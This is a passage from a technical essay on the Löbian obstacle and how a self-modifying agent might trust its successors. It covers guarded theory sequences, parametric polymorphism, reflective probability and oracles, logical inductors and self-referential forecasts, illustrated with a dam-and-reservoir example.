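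Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this third attempt by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) now be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory and much stronger than arithmetic. The new axioms let Tₙ use the soundness of Tₙ₊₁ only if ψ(n) holds. Assuming ZF is consistent, arithmetic can verify each case of ψ(n) by a finite calculation, so every Tₙ can use the soundness of the next theory. But T₀ cannot prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for all n, so it can no longer shift its proofs up the sequence.

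To prove that T₀ is consistent, suppose it proves 0 = 1. Then one of the new axioms used in that proof must be false, which requires that ψ(0) is true and that T₁ proves something false. The same argument applies to T₁, then to T₂, and so on, so ψ(n) holds for all n, which means that ZF is consistent. This reasoning can be formalized in a modest extension of arithmetic, so if T₀ were inconsistent, that extension would prove the consistency of ZF. It is too weak to do so, so T₀ must be consistent.

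This construction is an exception to the obstacle. Every theory in the sequence contains T, so none is weaker than T. However, T₀ proves a false theorem. It can still show that if ψ(n) held for all n, it could shift its proofs as before and derive a contradiction. It therefore proves that some n codes a contradiction in ZF, even though it can prove for each particular n that n does not.

That false theorem could affect what the agent does. Suppose its goal is for a gate to open eventually, and it can build a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and opens the gate when it finds one. T₀ proves that this machine will open the gate, so the agent may build it, but if ZF is consistent, the gate will never open. This example is new.

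### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described a related failure in 2013. An agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. At each step it can press the button or leave the job to its successor, and it may take either option if it can prove that someone will then press the button.

Suppose the agent's theory lets it trust its successor's proofs fully. The agent can then reason that if it leaves the job, the successor will either press the button or leave the job too, because pressing is always available and provably works. The successor will choose only an option that it has proved leads to a press, and what it proves is true. So someone will press the button, and the agent may leave the job. Every later agent can reason the same way, and if they all prefer to wait, nobody ever presses the button.

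Every agent in this story follows its rule. The endless sequence of guarded theories allows this reasoning when the agent at step n uses Tₙ. The consistency of these theories does not make them trustworthy, because a consistent theory can still prove that someone will press a button that nobody presses. The descending chain avoids the paradox because the agent with the weakest theory has no successor it can trust and must press the button itself.

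In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that, in a model based on formal logic, simple approaches either stop an agent from justifying obviously safe changes to itself (the Löbian obstacle) or let it postpone an important task forever. A solution therefore has to let an agent trust its successors enough to delegate to them, but not so much that the task never gets done.

### Parametric polymorphism

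Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction comes closest to such a solution. It adds one symbol, κ, to the language of T. The symbol stands for a whole number about which the theory assumes almost nothing. Let T_κ be the new theory, with □ now referring to its proofs. Its extra axioms are

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ − 1]),

where φ[κ − 1] is φ with every κ replaced by κ − 1. As long as κ is positive, whatever T_κ proves is true for the next smaller value.

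T_κ does not contradict Löb's theorem, because it cannot prove that κ is positive. If φ does not mention κ, T_κ proves only that κ > 0 implies □φ → φ.

T_κ is consistent if the theorems of T are true of the whole numbers. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition is false. Now suppose all of T_κ's axioms are true when κ is n. Then all its theorems are also true when κ is n. So if T_κ proves φ, then φ is true with n in place of κ. When κ is n + 1, κ − 1 is n, so φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ, and the new axioms hold. By induction, T_κ's axioms are all true together for every whole number κ, so they cannot lead to a contradiction.

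The reservoir problem now has a solution, as long as the goal has a deadline. This application is new. Suppose r steps remain until morning when the parent decides, and r − 1 remain when the successor acts. The parent no longer requires a proof that building the successor leads to G. It requires a proof of the weaker claim that it leads to

κ ≥ r → G,

and the successor uses the same rule with r − 1 in place of r.

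Suppose the successor opens the south gate. It has then proved that, if it opens the gate, κ ≥ r − 1 implies G. If κ ≥ r, then κ is positive, so the parent can use the axiom to conclude that κ − 1 ≥ r − 1 implies G. Since κ ≥ r, G follows. The parent can therefore approve the successor without doing the month of work, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way. T_κ is true when κ = r, so the village does stay dry.

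This rule also prevents endless postponement. When no steps remain, the condition κ ≥ 0 is always true, so the last agent must prove G outright. If the goal has no deadline, an agent can instead require that someone press the button within κ steps. T_κ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0, only pressing now meets the requirement, so the agent presses the button. The drawback is that it would press now even if a reliable successor could do the job better tomorrow.

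The main drawback is that the parent never proves G, only that G holds if κ is large enough. Concluding G from this requires someone outside T_κ who knows that κ can be any whole number. Soares acknowledges in his walkthrough that it is unclear what κ means to the agent or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe T_κ.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed a related technique called model polymorphism for HOL, a logic that computer theorem provers use. Their construction assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sizes so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers their paper.

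### Claims that are assertible but perhaps not true

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with simpler situations than a successor that acts. Suppose an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. If both use the same theory, the agent learns only that φ is provable (□φ) and must check the proof line by line before acting on φ. Or suppose the agent can easily show that a proof of φ exists, but the proof is too long for anyone to write out. Both problems disappear if the agent's rule lets it act on □φ whenever it may act on φ.

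Weaver gives two cases that this change does not solve. In one, the agent proves "φ or □φ". Either half ought to justify the action, but the agent cannot tell which one holds. In the other, the agent proves that, for every n, T proves A(n), but it needs to conclude that A(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a suitable theory could always make this inference. Weaver showed that no consistent theory can if it contains arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that, for every n, it proves A(n). Either n does not code such a proof, which a calculation confirms, or it does, and then T proves everything. The inference would therefore give T a proof of its own consistency.

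Weaver's own proposal adds a predicate "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from φ to "φ is assertible" but not the reverse. He leaves out the reverse step because accepting it would mean endorsing all proofs at once, including proofs that use that same step. He also drops the rule that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves, as a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. The proof shows that the axioms are assertible and that each rule of inference preserves assertibility.

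The agent may then take an action if it proves either φ or "φ is assertible". This solves all four cases. In the "φ or □φ" case, for instance, both halves imply that φ is assertible. Weaver also proved that if the original theory's theorems about arithmetic are true, the new system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The original theory's consistency alone does not guarantee this. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but the system built from it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

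In the reservoir example, the simplest way to use this result is to let the successor reason but not act. The successor tries to prove that the south gate is safe, and if it succeeds, the parent opens the gate. Weaver suggests this restriction. For a self-modifying agent, it could mean that some parts of its code are off limits.

The old difficulty returns when a successor acts for itself. If the successor needs to show that G is assertible, the parent can show only that it is assertible that G is assertible. Each generation back adds another layer, so any fixed number of layers eventually runs out. Weaver lets the number of layers be an unspecified constant for each agent, κ₁ for the parent, κ₂ for its successor and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. The axioms are still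 consistent, since any finite number of them have a solution. Weaver thought the delegation problem in its present form was unlikely to have a standard solution.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the theorem by describing a different kind of belief. What its agents know is true, but they do not always know whether they know something, and they believe things only on strong evidence. Löb's theorem cannot be derived for belief or knowledge in this logic. The logic may describe people well, but it does not help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory containing arithmetic, because the derivability conditions are then mathematical facts that the agent cannot choose to give up. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noting that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

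### Agents that search only for short proofs

Löb's theorem might seem irrelevant to real agents, since they cannot search through all proofs. Let □ₖφ mean that T has a proof of φ with at most k characters. T proves □ₖφ → φ for each particular k and φ. If a proof that short exists, T proves φ. If none exists, T proves this through a finite check of every string of up to k characters.

However, checking every string takes far more work than the successor's search, so the parent gains nothing. It would need one general argument that covers proofs of any length, and Critch proved that a version of Löb's theorem applies to such an argument. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. If T proves, for all k at once, that a proof of p(k) within the limit implies p(k), then T proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster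 than a minimum that Critch estimates is proportional to log k for realistic theorem provers, so it applies even to quite tight limits.

In the reservoir example, let k set both the length of the successor's search and the size of the dam, and let p(k) be "if the successor opens the south gate of dam k, the village stays dry". If the parent could prove in general that every such search gives true results, it could also prove directly that the gate is safe for all large k. Critch did not apply his theorem to successors, so this application is new.

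Critch applied his bounded version of Löb's theorem to a problem where it helps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch considered programs that can read each other's source code. FairBotₖ searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two copies of FairBotₖ play each other, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and he reports that none of them at first gave both the correct answer and a valid reason.

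Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If a proof of p(k) with at most k characters exists, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication from the code for all k, so by Critch's theorem T proves p(k) for all large k. The same reasoning works for different programs that follow a similar rule, and such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

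FairBot can satisfy □ₖp(k) → p(k) because finding the proof causes the cooperation that the proof is about. The successor at the reservoir opens the south gate if it finds a proof that the gate is safe, but finding the proof doesn't affect whether the channel will hold the water.

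## Probability distributions that describe themselves

Two copies of FairBot cooperate because proving that they will cooperate makes them do so. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere and the road stays clear. Such cases seem to pose a problem for natural latents, because the theory starts from a probability distribution over observables. If the observables react to the distribution, there may be no distribution that describes them correctly.

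### A map inside its own territory

Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has to reason about itself as just another physical system. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (Wentworth, 2019), a response to their post *Embedded World-Models*, argues that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. An agent's model of the world is smaller than the world, so it has to leave out information and still answer some questions reliably.

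The map is also part of the territory, so things in the territory can react to its predictions. Wentworth imagined a troll in the department of transportation who checks Google's traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. The map can also become wrong if enough drivers follow it to a quiet route and fill it. He suggested that Google could be as accurate as possible by choosing at random among a few routes. Google and the drivers would then reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

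Wentworth admitted that this game had no rules yet, because he had not said what the map should achieve. He expected a good theory of ordinary maps to supply the rules, so he divided the work into two levels. Level one is a theory of abstraction between causal models, including models that contain a copy of themselves. Level two covers changes to the process that makes the maps, including self-improvement and tiling.

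A commenter replied that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. People use probabilities for what they do not know, but they may also have to treat an event as random because it depends on their belief about it and would contradict any definite prediction. The commenter suspected that these two uses of probability might be fundamentally different.

Wentworth thought this concern pointed to the right problem, but he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought an interpretation covering both cases was missing and would come from studying how to throw information away. Suppose someone rolls a 3 and a 5 with two dice and wants to forget the sum but remember as much else as possible. They can write a list with one possible roll for each sum from 2 to 12, putting the real roll in the place for 8 and choosing the other ten at random. The list keeps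 some information about the roll and none about the sum. The best way to forget the sum therefore involves randomness, even though nothing in the example refers to itself.

### Forecasts that change the traffic

In a simple hypothetical version of the traffic map, the map announces the probability p that the main road will jam, and drivers respond so that a jam occurs with probability 1 − p. If the map announces 90%, most drivers stay away and the road jams 10% of the time. This self-describing forecast is right only when p = 1/2. That value is a fixed point of the rule p → 1 − p, meaning that the rule maps it to itself.

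Now suppose a saboteur jams the road exactly when p, the announced probability of a jam, is below 1/2. Every announcement below 1/2 makes a jam certain, and every other announcement makes it impossible, so no announcement is correct. This happens because the actual probability of a jam drops from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2 without taking any value in between.

If the saboteur may act at random when p is exactly 1/2, the announcement 1/2 is correct when he jams the road half the time. His probability of jamming the road at that threshold can now be anything from 0 to 1, so the graph of his responses has no gap and must cross the line on which forecast and outcome agree. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to many quantities at once. Roughly, some forecast is an acceptable response to itself if each possible forecast has a non-empty set of acceptable responses, mixtures of acceptable responses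 to a forecast are also acceptable, and the responses have no gap like the one in the saboteur's original graph.

A correct forecast also exists if the saboteur's instruments are imprecise. Suppose the saboteur misreads the announcement by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, with every error equally likely. The probability of a jam then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announcement rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so an announcement of 0.5 is correct. But if the saboteur has perfect instruments and always leaves the road open at exactly 0.5, every forecast is wrong.

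### A language that contains its own probabilities

The saboteur's counterpart in logic is the liar sentence, which asserts its own falsehood. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a correct definition of truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a liar sentence in it. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from MIRI, where the work began, explains that an older remedy leaves the liar sentence undefined but makes many ordinary sentences undefined too, whereas most meaningful claims already call for probabilities.

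Let P be a coherent distribution over sentences. Add a symbol Prob to the language so that sentences can refer to P's own values. P(φ) is the actual number, while Prob("φ") is an expression in the language, and P may be wrong about its value. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why P can't be completely right about its own values. Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when P is certain (assigns probability 1) that Prob("φ") does. Suppose this holds, and take a sentence G equivalent to Prob("G") < 1. If P(G) < 1, then P is certain that Prob("G") < 1, so it is certain of G, and P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P is certain that Prob("G") < 1, so P(G) < 1, and both cases end in contradiction.

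The paper keeps only one direction. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob("φ") < b) = 1.

P then describes its own probabilities to within any margin of error above zero, but not exactly. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result in 2013, illustrates this with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P gave the statement more than 30%, it would give probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to the statement, which is a contradiction. If P gave it less than 30%, it would have to give it probability 1, which is also a contradiction. P must therefore give it exactly 30%. P then gives probability 1 to this value lying between 29.999% and 30.001%, but only 30% to its being below 30%. This uncertainty plays the same role as the saboteur's random choice at the threshold.

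The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The acceptable responses to a candidate P′ are the coherent distributions that are certain of every statement of the form "a < Prob("φ") < b" that correctly describes P′. At least one always exists, because Prob can be interpreted as P′, and any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable. The strict inequalities remain true if P′ changes slightly, so if a sequence of candidates and acceptable responses to them converges, the limiting response is acceptable for the limiting candidate. The theorem then gives a distribution that is an acceptable response to itself, which means it is certain of every statement of this form that correctly describes it. The proof does not show how to compute one.

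For the sentence G above, the weakened rule gives P(G) = 1, so P assigns probability 1 to Prob("G") being below 1. For each n, it also assigns probability 1 to Prob("G") being above 1 − 1/n. No ordinary number satisfies all these conditions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every such P gives all its weight to non-standard models, which satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theory T₀ had a similar defect, since it proved that some number codes a contradiction in ZF.

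P also can't believe the general statement that it describes itself correctly. Let R be the sentence "Prob is a coherent distribution and satisfies the reflection rule". Anyone who assumes R can repeat the reasoning about G inside the language and conclude that Prob("G") = 1, which makes G false. So R implies that G is false. But P is certain of G, so P(R) = 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind. The result came out of an attempt to build a distribution that gives its own reflection rule positive probability and gains confidence by repeatedly conditioning on it, which the result rules out. A coherent P can be certain of its own coherence and of the reflection rule, but only if it actually breaks the rule. Commenters asked whether a general statement with a fixed margin of error might escape the result, and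 a sketched argument against this may rule out only a slightly stronger statement. Löb's theorem sets a similar limit on the soundness schema, though here P does believe every individual instance.

### Programs that ask about themselves

Reflective oracles instead put the randomness in the oracle's answers. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues developed the idea in 2015, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a compact definition. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above a threshold p. Suppose the program always halts with output 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with probability q. The oracle must answer yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random, making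 a fresh choice each time. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle treats the missing probability as divided between 0 and 1 in some fixed way.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through a "liar" program. One can picture it asking the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then doing the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always said no, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong, so the oracle must say yes exactly half the time.

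*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that reflective oracles exist using the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) streamlines the proof for an oracle that handles every question. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means a program can produce estimates that converge to that oracle's answers, but there is no general way to tell when they are close.

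No reflective oracle is computable, by an argument close to theirs. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle says yes about that same program, instead of asking and getting one random answer. The program could output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle could not answer at random, and either answer would be wrong.

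The device lets a reasoner include itself in its own model of the world. The best predictor for a class of ordinary hypotheses is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class, so it cannot be one of them. Kusum starts from a predictor that uses a reflective oracle, belongs to its own hypothesis class, and is never much worse than any hypothesis in that class. Alice could then have a hypothesis about Bob that includes Bob's hypotheses about Alice.

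This solution doesn't meet the standard in Wentworth's post. He wanted a theory that finds agents inside the environment, so everything in it had to be computable, without "oracles or non-constructive existence theorems or other such magic". The commenter also called reflective oracles basically unrealistic. The 2013 distribution fails the same standard because the proof shows that it exists without constructing it.

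### Prices that refer to themselves

A logical inductor, a market for mathematical sentences that no efficient trader can exploit, meets that standard. For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price on day n were 70 cents, the sentence would be true and a trader who bought would gain 30 cents. If it were 90 cents, the sentence would be false and a trader who sold would gain 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, and comes so close that no trader can tell whether it is slightly above or below. Like the saboteur with imprecise instruments, traders cannot react sharply at exactly 80 cents, because their orders vary continuously with prices.

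*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates the same question with a person. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks you how likely this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." Answering 80% is reasonable if you expect your probability to be close to 80% at that time and can't tell which side of 80% it will be on.

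An inductor also learns facts about its own prices. Suppose an efficient program lists statements such as "on day n, the price of φₙ is between 40 and 60 cents". As n grows, the inductor's prices for the true statements approach $1 and its prices for the false ones approach $0. Inductors are not exact on any given day, but they are computable, and the facts they are uncertain about are settled when that day's prices come out.

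### Natural latents at a fixed point

The following applications of the natural latent conditions are new, and no outside reviewer has checked them.

Let X₁ and X₂ be pictures from two cameras on the road that jams with probability 1 − p. Both pictures show whether the road is jammed, and they have nothing else in common. If the map's forecast is 1/2, its distribution over X₁ and X₂ is correct, and the jam is an exact natural latent with one bit of entropy, like the shared coin in the three-coin example. The translation theorem still applies even though the forecast helped to cause the distribution, because the theorem places no restriction on how the distribution came about.

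With the precise saboteur, no distribution is correct. If the map gives a 40% chance of a jam, the jam has 0.97 bits of entropy under the map's distribution, but its actual entropy is zero because the saboteur is certain to act. One can still check the conditions against the map's distribution, but doing so reveals little about the road.

The conditions also bear on the commenter's suspicion that uncertainty and forced randomness differ. If the liar program is run twice with the same reflective oracle, the outputs X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, because the oracle makes a fresh random choice each time. A constant is then a natural latent, and there is no shared concept to translate. In the case of the inductor's sentence about 80 cents, suppose two people each look up the price after day n and report whether it was below 80 cents. Their reports always agree. Before day n, the inductor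 gives a probability of about 80% that each report will be yes, so the truth of the sentence is a natural latent with about 0.72 bits of entropy.

So the commenter was right that the cases differ, but ordinary probability can represent both if we look at the joint distribution of two observations instead of the probability of one. This favours Wentworth's expectation that beliefs would still look like probabilities. Some approaches, however, abandon single probabilities. *How to express self-referential probability* develops a construction, modelled on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences get only upper and lower bounds. Calculating entropy requires a single number for each probability, so anyone who adopted this account would have to restate the natural latent conditions.

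Something similar applies to games. At a Nash equilibrium, players who randomize do so independently, so a constant is always a natural latent over their moves and the equilibrium gives them no shared concept. At a correlated equilibrium, players respond to a common signal, as drivers do at a crossing with a traffic light. The light, or at least the part of it that both drivers' moves reveal, is a natural latent. The commenter preferred correlated equilibria for another reason, that there are fairly good accounts of how players might learn to reach them.

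### More than one fixed point

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many. For example, the liar program can be changed to output what the oracle returns instead of the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is also correct, and so is answering yes half the time. Reflective oracles can therefore disagree, and the class of hypotheses in Kusum's paper depends on which oracle one chooses at the start.

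The 2013 distributions have the same freedom. In one comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an agent can take $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless a certain self-referential sentence is true. The sentence has probability 10%, so the gamble is worth $9 on average. But the commenter sketched a distribution that satisfies the reflection rule and under which the agent is certain to take the $5. According to the distribution's description of itself, the sentence is more than 50% likely given that the agent gambles. The agent never gambles, so nothing corrects this belief. In another comment, the writer suggested that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a corresponding reflective distribution, but had not yet worked carefully through the proof.

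As with the two sentences about the consistency of arithmetic, disagreement between fixed points does not harm translation if the connection between the observables does not depend on the forecast. Alice and Bob may live in cities with different traffic and different correct forecasts, but in both cities two cameras on one road show the same jam. Kusum proves a related result for learning. If every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, the predictor learns to predict the even bits, even if no program could generate the odd ones. This holds for any reflective oracle, so Alice and Bob could use different oracles and still come to share the concept of the repeated bit, as long as that bit keeps taking both values by chance.

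Translation fails when the forecast creates the connection. Suppose two countries each have two banks, and each bank has an independent 10% chance of a damaging rumour in any year. In Alice's country, the official forecast is that a run on one bank always spreads to the other. Depositors at the second bank read the forecast and withdraw their money as soon as the first bank is in trouble, so the forecast is correct. In Bob's country, the forecast is that runs never spread, so depositors stay calm and that forecast is also correct.

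Alice sees both banks in her country fail together 19% of the time, and "panic" is an exact natural latent for her, with 0.70 bits of entropy. Bob sees two unrelated banks in his country, so a constant works as his natural latent, and nothing in his model corresponds to "panic". Neither is mistaken, and the people and banks in the two countries may have been identical until someone published a forecast.

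The theory of natural latents has no rule for choosing between these fixed points, so it doesn't yet supply the rules that Wentworth expected from a theory of ordinary maps. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, the commenter argued that the choice depends on how a reasoner reaches an equilibrium, which studying equilibria alone leaves out. Some equilibria attract reasoners from a wide range of starting points and others from few or none. On the road that jams with probability 1 − p, a map that starts at 0.3 and is reset each day to the previous day's true probability alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 and never reaches 1/2. If each country's forecaster reports only what happened in earlier years, each country stays where it started.

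Wentworth replied that it would be far easier to understand agents that make a single decision before studying the processes that produce them, much as people understood what cats want long before they knew about evolution. That order may be right for describing one agent, but the bank example shows that history matters when there are two. A successor that inherits its parent's forecasts starts at the parent's fixed point and stays there if small errors die out. A successor built from scratch may start somewhere else. If it takes over the forecasts in Alice's country and announces that runs do not spread, it will be correct, and its model will contain nothing that corresponds to the panics its parent wanted it to prevent.

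## Trusting a successor without proof

The successor at the reservoir opens the south gate only when it has a proof. A more realistic successor would act when it was confident enough, say 95% sure that the channel would hold. The parent would then need a reason to think that what the successor is 95% sure of is usually true. If Löb's theorem has a counterpart for probabilities, replacing proof with high confidence might not help.

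### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong looked for such a counterpart in April 2013, after a MIRI workshop. He considered a system that assigns probabilities to sentences and has a symbol, Prob, for its own probabilities, like the distribution that Christiano and his co-authors had just described. "The theory proves φ" becomes "the system is certain of φ". Let □ₛφ mean that Prob("φ") is at least 1 − s, so that s is the amount of doubt allowed. The derivability conditions become:

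- If the system is certain of φ, it is certain of □ₛφ for every s above 0.
- □ₛ(φ → χ) → (□ₜφ → □ₛ₊ₜχ). Doubts about two premises add up.
- □ₛφ → □ₜ□ₛ₊ₘφ, for every t and m above 0.

The last condition contains a margin, m, because the system, like that distribution, knows its own probabilities only approximately.

This margin breaks Löb's proof. Suppose the system is certain that if φ has a probability of at least 94%, then φ is true. Let ψ be equivalent to "if ψ has a probability of at least 95%, then φ". The proof runs as before and establishes that φ is true if ψ has a probability of at least 95.1%. But proving ψ requires the same result for 95%. Shrinking the margin doesn't fix the proof, which works only if the margin is zero. A reader asked why the system could not reason about all margins at once. Armstrong replied that it would then infer "the probability is zero" from "the probability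 is below every positive number", which brings back the exactness that causes trouble.

Armstrong showed that the probabilistic theorem is false for any such system that is certain that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a different proof could not have avoided the gap. The system is certain that 0 ≠ 1, so it is certain that "0 ≠ 1" has a probability of at least 99%, and therefore that "0 = 1" has at most 1%. It is then also certain of the statement "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 95%, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the premise is false. A probabilistic Löb theorem would make it certain that 0 = 1. This argument does not work in Peano arithmetic, because proving there that "0 = 1" has no proof would amount to Peano arithmetic proving its own consistency.

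Armstrong left open whether a system that is certain of "if φ has any probability above zero, then φ" must also be certain of φ. The counterexample does not apply to this version, because the system can be certain that the probability of "0 = 1" is below 1%, below 0.1% and so on, without being certain that it is zero. He thought this version harmless because, for a system that knows its probabilities only approximately, "φ has a probability above zero" is almost always true, so it is unsurprising if anything that follows from it is also true.

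*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb theorem in order to analyse "truth-teller" sentences, such as "this sentence is probably true". Löb's theorem settles the corresponding sentence in arithmetic, "this sentence is provable". By its own definition, that sentence is true if it is provable, so arithmetic proves it. The probabilistic version remains unsettled, because a distribution describes itself correctly whether it gives the sentence probability 1 or 0. In a new use of the truth-teller, the distribution that gives it 0 is another counterexample to the probabilistic theorem, since it assigns probability 1 both to the claim that the sentence is true if probable and to the claim that the sentence is false.

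Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from trusting its own confidence, but that alone gives the system no reason to do so. The trust also has to take a weaker form than "if I am 95% sure of rain, it will rain". Someone who is 97% sure of rain should not be certain of that statement, because they are certain of the premise and only 97% sure of the conclusion. The parent needs to trust instead that a claim is at least 95% likely given that the successor is more than 95% sure of it. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky warned that the 2013 distribution did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would take a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

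### What an inductor believes about its own theory

Logical inductors are computable. For an inductor over Peano arithmetic, let Con(m) be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 with m or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every computable function f, the price of Con(f(n)) on day n tends to $1. Since f can grow very fast, the inductor comes to trust arithmetic for proofs far longer than anyone could write. But the claim that no proof of any length ends in 0 = 1 is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, and its price tends to a limit below $1.

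The inductor learns the same kind of trust in any consistent theory, including theories stronger than its own, such as standard set theory. An algorithm that assumed consistency until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on this test, but much worse with inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

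A parent that uses an inductor can therefore get around the obstacle when its successor relies on proofs. This application is new. Suppose there is a list of dams, and the successor at dam n searches for proofs of up to f(n) symbols that the south gate is safe. For each n, the sentence "if the successor finds such a proof, the gate is safe" is a theorem, because a long enough finite check would establish it. These sentences are also easy to write down, so by provability induction their prices tend to $1, and the parent comes to rely on the successor without repeating its searches. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem limits what arithmetic can prove about all the dams at once, but the inductor doesn't need a general proof.

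This covers one step of delegation, from a parent that uses probabilities to a successor that uses proofs. If the successor also uses probabilities, the parent has to trust the successor's probabilities.

### Trusting later prices

When beliefs change only because of new observations, probability theory guarantees a kind of self-trust, because today's probability equals the expected value of the probability one will have after seeing the evidence. A logical inductor also changes its prices by computing for longer, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for it. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of sentences that an efficient program can write out, and let Lₙ be the inductor's price for φₙ on a later day, such as day n + 1 or day 2ⁿ. As n grows, the difference between the inductor's price for φₙ on day n and its expected value for Lₙ on day n tends to zero.

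Agreement on average is weaker than trust, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out. Suppose someone gives φ a probability of 50% today and expects to be certain tomorrow, with equal chances of being certain that it is true or that it is false. If they also believe that tomorrow's certainty will be mistaken either way, their expected probability for tomorrow still matches today's 50%, but they should bet against their later self.

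The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let 1(φₙ) equal 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. For a threshold p, let Ind(Lₙ > p) equal 0 if the later price is at most p and 1 if it is clearly above p, and let it rise steadily from 0 to 1 in a narrow band just above p. Let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Lₙ > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[Ind(Lₙ > p)],

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that tends to zero as n grows. Dividing by the expected value on the right gives the rough reading: given that the later price will be above p, φₙ is at least p likely now.

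Suppose that on day n the inductor prices "the south channel of dam n will hold" at 30 cents, and gives a 20% probability to its price being above 95 cents after a month of calculation. The theorem requires it to give a probability of at least 0.95 × 20% = 19% to the price rising above 95 cents and the channel holding. So although it now gives the channel only a 30% chance of holding, it gives at least 95% conditional on its later price being above 95 cents.

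If this condition failed, a trader could profit. Suppose the inductor priced the combined claim at 12 cents and the claim "the later price will be above 95 cents" at 20 cents. The trader could buy one share of the combined claim and sell 0.95 shares of the second claim, collecting 19 − 12 = 7 cents. If the later price turns out to be above 95 cents, the combined claim is worth the same as φₙ, which the trader can sell for enough to cover the 95 cents owed. If not, both claims are worthless and the trader keeps the 7 cents. A market that kept making this mistake would lose without limit.

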